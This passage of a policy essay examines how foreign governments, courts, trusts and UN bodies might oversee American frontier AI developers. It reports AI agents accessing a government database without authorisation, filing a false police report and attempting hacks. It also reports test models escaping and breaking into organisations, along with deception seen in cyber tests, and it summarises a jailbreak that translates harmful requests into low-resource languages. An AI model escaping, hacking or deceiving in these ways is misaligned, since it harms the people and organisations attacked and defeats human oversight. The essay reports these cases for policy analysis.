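Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", the company said when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington, joined in 2025. The chair, Buddy Shah, has spent a career on health programmes in poor countries, so at least one trustee has known a good deal about life in the Global South. In January 2026 the trustees added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026). Later that year Cuéllar left the trust to work for Anthropic, which said the trustees would select a successor in the usual way.

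The trust's members have a broad outlook, but nobody in Malawi or Indonesia chose them or could replace them, and nobody in Ohio could replace them either. Ayres and Braithwaite counted on rival groups to replace a captured seat-holder, and the trust has no such rivals. One of its members has gone to work for the company it oversees.

Anthropic's founders have also kept considerable power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the company's filing for a public share offering, its seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share, while the trust continues to elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have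 left, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage here. Bonta and Jennings don't need OpenAI's consent to stay in office, and they can take it to court.

### Suing on behalf of every human being

American public-interest groups can sue AI developers without first being given a role in overseeing them. On 12 November 2026, the non-profits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing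 research into more capable systems.

The suit claims to protect nearly everyone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers throughout to "the public" and warns that the developers see a real chance of killing "literally every human being on the planet". Its opening list of incidents in which AI agents acted on their own includes unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, alongside a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico.

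The plaintiffs ask the court to protect humanity, but their right to sue depends on a much narrower claim, that they suffered a loss themselves. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet that requirement if it had to divert its own resources to deal with the threat. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs told the court they had diverted resources from other planned work, presumably to meet this requirement.

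The 2023 ruling doesn't require the budget to be American, so a Kenyan organisation that had moved staff to respond to a developer's conduct in San Francisco could try the same argument. The argument might well fail, since California's courts presume that the statute doesn't reach conduct outside the state, and a judge might trace the Kenyan group's costs to events in Kenya. The group would also need money for years of litigation and a California lawyer, whereas the Alliance for Secure AI and its partners already have lawyers.

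If the suit succeeds, people everywhere will be safer from any harm the next models might have done, but they will also go without those models. California law lets the plaintiffs sue without consulting the people abroad who would be affected. A clinic in rural Bangladesh with no doctor, for example, may have more to gain from a better model than a hospital in Boston does, or more to fear from a cyberattack, since it has nobody to repair its computers.

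State officials are bringing similar cases. In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses the company of carelessly introducing ChatGPT to "Florida and the world", but it sues under Florida's consumer-protection statute. In September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida may not have caused the pause, but if it helped, one state's lawyers slowed down a product used all over the world, which is the sort of result that supporters of stand-ins want.

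### How domestic seats could keep foreigners out

Some people who welcome the lawsuits might still oppose the seats, because a seat can last for decades. An American group has American members and donors, and sometimes a legal duty to serve Americans, so it will spend its time on what Americans care about. Once it has a seat, it will influence who gets the next one, and will probably favour organisations like itself. The developer can also tell a minister from Ghana that it has already consulted the public. If all of this happens, Ghanaians will find it harder to get a seat than if the American group had never had one.

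These groups do have domestic ties, but the ties vary in strength. An attorney general's ties are set by law. A charity's are looser, because American tax law doesn't require a charity to help Americans, and some of the largest American foundations spend most of their money abroad. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the page announcing the suit, presents the group as a defender of "Main Street Americans and our families" and mentions suing on behalf of its members, but it also describes a trade programme meant to help "workers across borders". A group funded by members' dues probably has less freedom to help people abroad than one funded by a foundation, though the foundation-funded group answers to fewer people.

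Domestic ties don't always determine a group's priorities. In the late 1990s the United States was pressing South Africa to drop a law that would let it obtain cheaper versions of patented medicines, including drugs for HIV. Vice President Al Gore, who was involved in the talks, was running for president. American AIDS activists, who could vote against him when South Africans couldn't, began interrupting his campaign in June 1999. The administration reduced its pressure on South Africa within months. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered officials not to oppose such laws in sub-Saharan Africa if they widened access to HIV medicines.

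That is surrogate accountability at its best. The American activists had help from the South African patients they were acting for, who had organised the Treatment Action Campaign and could say what was needed. But the activists had no official position to lose, and one success doesn't show how often American groups take up foreigners' causes. Labour-standards schemes, in which campaigners in rich countries monitor factories abroad, offer a longer record. The OpenAI episode is evidence against relying on American groups, since a charity meant to benefit all of humanity took advice from Americans and then opened its first community fund to Americans only.

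The fear that seat-holders will pick people like themselves fits Anthropic's trust, where the trustees choose their own successors. It only partly fits ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. In 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five directors, one for each region of the world. Two years later its board abolished the elections but kept a rule that every region must have at least one director. Foreigners still had seats, but the public had lost the power to choose who filled them. That kind of entrenchment is subtler than shutting foreigners out, and perhaps more likely with AI.

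A developer could present a consultation of Americans as a global one, but this is more likely to persuade American legislators than foreign officials. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a model and called the result "public input". Foreign officials can easily reply that the people consulted were Americans, and OpenAI itself said that its commission's sources represented 7 million Americans. Developers sometimes consult people abroad too, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it surveyed about 1,000 people from a number of countries. American legislators, who would be the ones creating the seats, don't answer to foreign voters and may be glad to hear that the consulting is over.

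### What people abroad would get instead

Even if this argument were sound, it would show only that seats for American groups are worse for foreigners than some alternative. The available alternative may be that nobody gets a seat. If Public Citizen turned down a seat, that seat wouldn't go to an organisation in Accra instead.

An American group with a seat could also carry complaints from abroad. If its members could read the regulator's files, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, any Nigerian members could read them too, though the legislature would very likely add an exception for national security. Without that access, a Nigerian hospital could still send its evidence to the group, which could raise the matter with the regulator or go to court. The hospital would depend on the group's goodwill, but it already depends on the goodwill of officials who don't have to reply.

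The entrenchment argument therefore supports putting conditions on the seats more than it supports refusing them. A statute could give each seat a fixed term, require its holder to accept complaints from anywhere and publish their outcomes, and bar holders from choosing their successors. These conditions are much easier to write into the original bill than to add ten years later, when the groups with seats will have a stake in keeping the rules unchanged.

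### Shared dangers and divided interests

How much people abroad lose by relying on a stand-in depends on the subject. Nigerians and Americans both want to avoid an engineered pandemic, so an American group doesn't need to ask Nigerians whether to prevent one, though people may still disagree about how much progress to give up for safety, as with the clinic in Bangladesh.

American public-interest groups and people abroad have conflicting interests over wages. An American union with a role in overseeing AI developers might ask them to move data labelling from Kenyan contractors to better-paid workers in Texas. That would serve the union's members, but the Kenyans would lose their jobs. Access to models can also divide Americans from people abroad. American institutions got Mythos 5 back before Anthropic's partners abroad did, and an association of American hospitals would have had good reason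 to lobby for that order.

Language is an intermediate case. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used an online translation tool to put harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% when the researchers could try several of the other languages. GPT-4 is long out of date and the figures don't describe current models, but they show that making a model safer in one language doesn't automatically make it safer in others. An American group that tested GPT-4 only in English would have passed it without finding that it was unsafe in Zulu.

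It would have left Americans unprotected too, because a criminal in Ohio can use a translation tool as easily as the researchers did. American groups therefore have a selfish reason to check whether a model will explain in Zulu how to make a weapon, but much less reason to check whether it gives a mother in Durban the right dose of medicine for her child.

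## The case for foreign governments using their own laws and markets

South Africa's parliament could require any company that offers medical advice by chatbot to prove that the advice, including the doses it recommends, is sound in Zulu, and could block companies that refuse. It could do this without waiting for an American group to test the model or for the US government to give South Africa a role in oversight.

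Supporters of this approach say that a government can set its own terms if it has something a developer wants. Nearly every government controls access to a market, and its courts can hear claims against foreign companies, as Kenya's did when content moderators sued Meta in Nairobi. A few governments also control a resource that developers need, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips.

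### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has more of this power than any other foreign regulator of American developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These powers apply wherever the developer is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

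Every provider must keep documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that act outside human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws.

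*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps by which the AI Office can escalate. It can first demand documents. If those leave doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then order the provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also penalize a developer that keeps its testers out, whereas British testers need the developer's consent.

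The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

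Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that a Commission spokesman had pointed out in September that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. In early December the Commission was still reading the companies' replies, so nobody yet knows how it will use its stronger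 powers.

It may not be able to use them on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and because the models escaped during testing, lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Officials may answer that the companies failed to assess the risks properly while doing the research. Either way, a government that regulates a market has the most power over a developer when the developer wants to sell something. If a model escapes before its release, or if the company builds it only for internal use, the government has no sale to block. The Commission could threaten the company's other products, but it would have to convince the EU's judges that the Act allows this.

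The AI Office is also short of staff. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

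The EU's AI Act offers people outside Europe some help, but it is limited. A hospital in Nairobi can probably send the AI Office a complaint, because the complaint tool is open to any person or organisation. But the Commission can order a developer to reduce a large-scale risk only if the risk exists "at Union level", so a danger confined to East Africa would not qualify. The hospital could still benefit indirectly if the developer extends a safeguard built for Europe to its users everywhere, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The EU would then be acting as a stand-in for Kenyans, who cannot vote out a European commissioner or California's attorney general.

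The Commission doesn't think its own law is enough, either. Henna Virkkunen, who runs its technology policy, is also seeking rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, on the grounds that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international.

### South Korea's local representatives

A government that wants answers from a foreign AI company first needs someone who has to reply. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a local office to appoint a domestic representative, who is legally responsible for responding to government inquiries and safety reports, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the Act also made South Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for the most capable AI systems.

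According to the US government's International Trade Administration, a company may need a representative if it passes one trillion won in total revenue (about $662 million), ten billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million average daily users in South Korea. Only a few foreign firms pass any of these thresholds, including Google and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press reports that they have complained that the rules discourage innovation or leave them unsure how to comply.

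The penalties are small. A company that appoints nobody faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), which is 0.003% of revenue for a company at the one-trillion-won threshold. The government has indicated that it will impose no fines for the first year. A commentary published by the privacy association IAPP calls the law "largely an empty shell".

That judgement is a little harsh, because companies often obey rules that cost them almost nothing. Digital Today reported that OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy one day before the deadline for a similar rule under privacy law, and that it has said it will follow the AI law's rule too. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. That power matters far more than the fine, and the representative gives the ministry someone to send the order to.

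### The blocking of Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia took the blunter step of blocking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X. At the start of January 2026, users were getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January. Malaysia did so a day later, after its communications regulator had sent X and xAI formal notices and decided from their replies that the companies were relying too heavily on users to report abuse.

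X had just limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, and that it would stop Grok generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, but kept the option of blocking Grok again. Reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get it to produce some sexualised images.

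The two governments can claim only part of the credit. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the day X changed its rules. The Commission began investigating X later that month under a different EU law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes an amendment to the AI Act that has since banned systems that generate such material. Because so many officials were acting at once, it is hard to tell which of them X was responding to.

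Grok was also easy to regulate, because anyone with a browser could see the harm and xAI could remove the feature without retraining the model. By contrast, an official in Jakarta would need expert testers to find out whether a new model could help somebody design a pathogen. X applied part of its remedy only where the images were illegal, so that part did not protect people in countries without such a law.

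### Why smaller countries have less force

The more a company earns in a market, the more it fears losing it. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, spread across countries in proportion to the size of their economies, and a regulator demands a safeguard that costs $100 million a year. The EU has about a sixth of the world economy, so the developer would earn more than $8 billion there and would build the safeguard. Kenya has about 0.1% of the world economy, so the developer would earn about $50 million there and would save money by leaving.

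This is too pessimistic in one respect, since a safeguard that already exists for Europe may cost very little to extend to Kenya. But companies have carried out threats to withdraw, even in much richer countries. In August 2023 Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law.

The home state can also make threats. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The economist Cristina Caffarra has accused the European Commission of giving in to pressure from Washington and weakening its plans to favour European technology suppliers (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

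A small country may also be unable to collect a fine. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award damages, but they generally won't enforce a foreign government's fine. If a developer has no office or bank account in Malawi, it has little reason to pay a Malawian fine unless it wants to keep operating there. And if the EU's AI Office, with the resources of 27 countries, struggles to hire enough specialists, a Malawian ministry may have nobody who can test a frontier model.

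John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the tripartism proposal, offered an answer in "Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies" (2006), which is about regulation in general. In Braithwaite's usual scheme, a regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to heavier penalties if the firm doesn't respond. Persuasion works because the firm knows that penalties can follow. A poor state often can't impose them, so Braithwaite suggested that it escalate by enlisting civil groups, professional bodies and other states, one after another, until together they can put more pressure on the firm than the state could alone.

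A Kenyan regulator worried about a model's medical advice could start by writing to the developer. If the reply was poor, the regulator could ask a university in Nairobi to document the errors, then send the evidence to the AI Office in Brussels, and finally to an American group willing to sue in California. None of these steps requires a large market or an expensive laboratory. The pressure on X in January 2026 similarly came from several places, although nobody in Jakarta had coordinated it.

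Each partner decides for itself whether to help. European officials had reason to act against sexualised images because Europeans were among the victims. They would have less reason to spend scarce staff time on errors in Swahili. Enlisting partners therefore works best for a country when stronger countries already share its complaint, though good evidence may persuade some of them to take up a complaint they don't share.

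### What governments asked for after the June suspension

When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, other governments had a strong reason to use whatever power they had, but most of them asked for access to be restored.

Leaders of the G7 were meeting in France that week. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them over lunch that it was in Europe's and America's "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models, The National reported. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington. European governments lobbied for "trusted partner" status, which could apply to countries or companies and would give them broader access to advanced models. India was there as a guest, but nobody at the lunch could speak for most of the other countries that had lost access.

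The allies had bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold essential parts of the AI chip supply chain, and argues that export controls on frontier AI cannot work without those countries. It proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over such controls.

This power is real, but it is hard to use against the United States. The Dutch government has restricted exports of chipmaking machines since 2023, after American pressure and mainly to keep them from China. The machines contain American parts, so the US government also has a say over their sale. A Dutch refusal to supply American chip factories would also take years to affect AI developers, because their existing chips would keep working. The threat might help the Netherlands win an exemption from the next suspension, but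 it would be a poor way to make a developer fix a dangerous model within a week.

Other politicians wanted models of their own. In early June, the Commission had published a plan that aims for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years, but had not settled who would pay. Canada had obtained access to Mythos only that month, and Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the suspension a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*).

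According to Outlook Business, the suspension revived an older disagreement in India about AI strategy. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, took it as evidence that "Bharat [India] must find her own way ahead" and urged Indian organisations to try smaller domestic and open models. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services, have argued that India would gain more by building useful applications than by racing to train the largest models. The government has chosen 12 companies to develop domestic models.

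An Indian company that builds a hospital's software on an American model may earn more than one that trains its own, but a US export order could cut off access to the model and disable the software. A domestic model would protect the hospital from that order, but the Indian government would still have no control over what American developers do.

### Four options for African governments

Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council's Africa Center, writes that African governments learned of the June order from the news. Abdillahi argues that they have fewer resources to fall back on than Europe does, with little capital or research capacity and almost no AI infrastructure, and proposes four partial remedies.

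Governments could require developers that serve regulated sectors such as banking to open regional headquarters and run their models on African servers. This would speed up the service and bring in some investment. But American export controls apply to the company and its technology wherever they are, so an order like the one in June could shut down a server in Nairobi too. The requirement would also make it more expensive to enter the market and might delay useful tools for clinics and farmers. Still, it may be the most valuable of the four as a form of oversight, because a local office gives courts and regulators property to seize and a person to question, much as South Korea's rule does.

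African countries could also buy from Chinese companies, which already supply parts of several of their AI systems, often at lower prices. Chinese models come with content controls that suit the Chinese government, and some Chinese infrastructure has allegedly contained back doors. Abdillahi calls this a choice between two dependencies. As a third option, African countries could pool money and computing power to develop their own AI. The African Union already has a strategy for this, but the work could take five to ten years.

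Abdillahi considers the remaining option, negotiating as a bloc, the most urgent. If the African Union took a single position, it could press to join the talks when Washington next decides who regains access to a model. Each country now makes its own deals with American officials and companies, and accepts poor terms.

Africa as a whole has about 2.5% of the world economy, so in the example above an African bloc would bring the developer about $1.25 billion, more than ten times the cost of the safeguard that Kenya couldn't obtain alone. But a bloc would be slow to act, as Abdillahi concedes. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it didn't take effect until 2023 because too few members had ratified it. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, so a bloc would have to agree on its position long before the next order.

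**Does the history of encryption support a bloc?** Abdillahi's main precedent is from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold weakened versions abroad. One common export version used a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted this way in eight days, using spare time on a network of computers. American customers could buy the same software with 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for any computer to try.

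In Abdillahi's account, the controls ended because open-source software made them hard to enforce, European countries jointly pressed for change, and companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. The EU won freer exports for its members first, and African countries benefited later without shaping the result. Abdillahi concludes that Africa should bargain as Europe did.

The lesson is fair, but the other two causes may have mattered more. Encryption software was short enough to print. Supporters of the program PGP exported its code as a book, which export controls didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model that way, because training one takes a huge number of chips. The closest equivalent is a trained model that its developer lets anyone download.

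### Open-weight models as a way out

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights, which determine how it responds. If the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that in the week of the suspension the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, all came from Chinese companies. An amount of output that cost $50 from Fable 5 cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models.

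A delay of a few months hardly matters to a ministry that wants to summarise documents or answer farmers' questions. It matters more to a team defending a power grid, because attackers may have the newer model. An open model also needs chips to run on, and the United States controls exports of the best ones.

Even a country that prefers American models benefits from having an alternative. If Kenya can move its clinics to a downloaded model within a month, it has less to fear from a developer's threat to leave and can hold out for better terms. The alternative can also make the US government more hesitant about the next export order, since every suspension sends customers to China. But Kenya has this bargaining power only if it has the trained staff and working computers it needs to switch.

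Open weights also let foreign publics test a model, which they can seldom do with other models. A university in Accra can check a downloaded model's medical advice in Twi without asking anyone, and retrain the model if the advice is bad. But the university gets the model only after its developer has trained and released it. Criminals can also download it and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall copies that people already have. Ghana has no more influence over a developer in Hangzhou than over one in San Francisco, and perhaps less, because the Chinese company may have no Ghanaian customers to lose.

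### Access to a model is not oversight of its developer

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, argues that Europe needs more than access to American models, which much of the diplomacy after June treated as the thing foreigners lacked. On 2 June Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 to look for flaws in European software before attackers did. The agency lost that access ten days later and could regain it in July. Access never gave Europeans a say in how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, how securely it tested the model, or how fast it built the next one.

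In July the UK AI Security Institute found alarming behaviour in Mythos 5 during cyber tests, and said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A European official with access to the model still could not have made Anthropic change it.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, so they could decide how to train and test them. The countries could pool their computers using new techniques that let data centres in different places work on the same training run, though nobody has demonstrated the newest of these at the scale of the largest models. Europe has only about a tenth of America's computing power for AI. Even if the partnership succeeded, its members would oversee their own developer but still need another way to influence OpenAI or Anthropic.

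Asking for access can also weaken a government's oversight. If a country needs Washington's approval to use the best model, it has a reason to regulate the American company that makes it less strictly. And if Washington keeps a model out of Europe altogether, the European Commission loses much of its power over that model, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market. The model could still harm Europeans, for example if a criminal obtained it in Texas and used it to attack a hospital in Warsaw.

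## The case for institutions in which every state has a say

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and about 0.006% of the world economy. The imaginary developer that would earn about $50 million a year in Kenya would earn about $3 million in Barbados, so it could refuse almost any demand from the Barbadian government and lose little revenue. But a cyberattack on the island's main hospital would hurt Barbadians as badly as an attack on a Warsaw hospital would hurt Poles.

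Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued at the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026 that because AI will affect every state, it needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026).

Two African governments made similar claims that week. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules". Both brought up minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, so its government can ask for a say as a supplier as well as a country that AI could harm. Other governments in the Global South had different priorities. Nigeria and Argentina were wary of regulation, India favored national models, and Pakistan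 worried that slowing AI down would let a few countries control access to it.

The number of delegations raising AI at the UN rose from five to 128 in four years, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

One reason for the forum to include every state is that the alternatives, such as the G7's code of conduct or the American-led group on AI supply chains, choose their own members and give outsiders no standing, as Schoemaker points out in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026). A country with something to trade can bargain its way in. Schoemaker says the others are left waiting, and must often give up the independence they hoped to protect in order to join. Schoemaker works for the United Nations University and so has a stake in the UN's importance, but the pattern is real. In 2024 the UN found that only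 the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none, as Chesterman notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026).

### The Security Council session

On 23 September France convened a Security Council session on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the 15 members that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to agree on common tests and on ways to verify what a model can do.

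These measures would mostly give other governments information. Restraint would depend on the two executives' word that they would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, Congo's foreign minister, told the same session that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of other people's technology, and objected to their receiving standards they had little part in writing. Congo could say this as a member because it holds one of the ten elected seats until the end of 2027. More than 50 UN members, including Barbados, have never held one.

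The Security Council is the only UN body that can force every member state to act. In 2004 it ordered all of them to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and it has made them freeze the assets of companies that help North Korea's weapons programme. In principle it could order every state to require tests of frontier models before release, or impose sanctions on a developer that refused. But the United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, are two of the five permanent members, and each can veto any such order. This gives them more control over the council than over any other UN body, while most other countries have no seat on it.

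### The UN's scientific panel

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for AI, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members after an open call drew more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve for three years, and no more than two may come from the same country.

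*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's members as coming from all five UN regions after a search across 140 countries. Americans can hold at most 5% of the seats, though by the panel's figures American machines provide about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Members serve in a personal capacity, as allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) explains, so a Kenyan member would not represent Kenya's government and could not take instructions from it.

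The panel reviews existing research on civilian AI and reports once a year. It doesn't test models and can't make developers hand over documents. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The Assembly had already told the panel not to be prescriptive.

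A small health ministry, such as Barbados's, has no staff to judge a developer's safety plan. It can still use the panel's assessment, which neither the developer nor the US government wrote. But the panel's experts have to work largely from what developers choose to publish. If a company keeps an accident secret, a panel with members from every region will miss it, just as an American panel would.

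### Two days in Geneva

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments, companies and other groups to discuss cooperation and share good practice (United Nations, 2026). It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 companies, charities, universities and other organisations also took part.

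The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, later published a summary. In UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary's abstract lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it;
- gaps in computing power, skills and institutions still decide who benefits, so poorer countries need sustained investment;
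- human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few, if any, governments would disagree with any of this, which is partly why the chairs could report it. The summary is their account of the discussion and places no duty on developers or states, so a company could send someone to Geneva to hear a minister from Malawi and have no obligation to respond.

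Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise nevertheless saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. After that the Assembly will have to renew it.

Schoemaker thinks talk can change what a government does if states review one another. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments take turns answering questions about their human-rights records. Nobody can order them to change anything, but some do. A similar review for AI could require the United States to explain in public why its officials had ignored an incident report. The main weakness is that the country under review may not attend, as happened when the United States stayed away from its own human-rights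 review in November 2025.

### Summits and company promises

Governments have also held a series of AI summits outside the UN. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, with 28 countries present, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. Each host sets the agenda and the guest list, so a country can attend only if it is invited. Chesterman writes that the series has also drifted away from safety. Organisers renamed the 2025 Paris meeting a summit on AI "action", and many attendees thought it resembled a trade show.

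The summits, unlike the UN, have produced voluntary commitments from the companies themselves. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. In New Delhi in February 2026, a group of developers that included Indian companies agreed to release anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in work. They also agreed to do more to test their models in different languages and cultures.

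The language commitment addresses a problem that an American stand-in might neglect, such as wrong medical advice in Zulu. But each developer chooses which languages to test, runs the tests and decides what to publish. If a developer skips Zulu, South Africans have nowhere to complain. Still, California, New York and Illinois now require the kind of safety plan that developers first offered voluntarily, and a South African legislator could likewise use the New Delhi commitment as the first draft of a law.

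### The network of safety institutes

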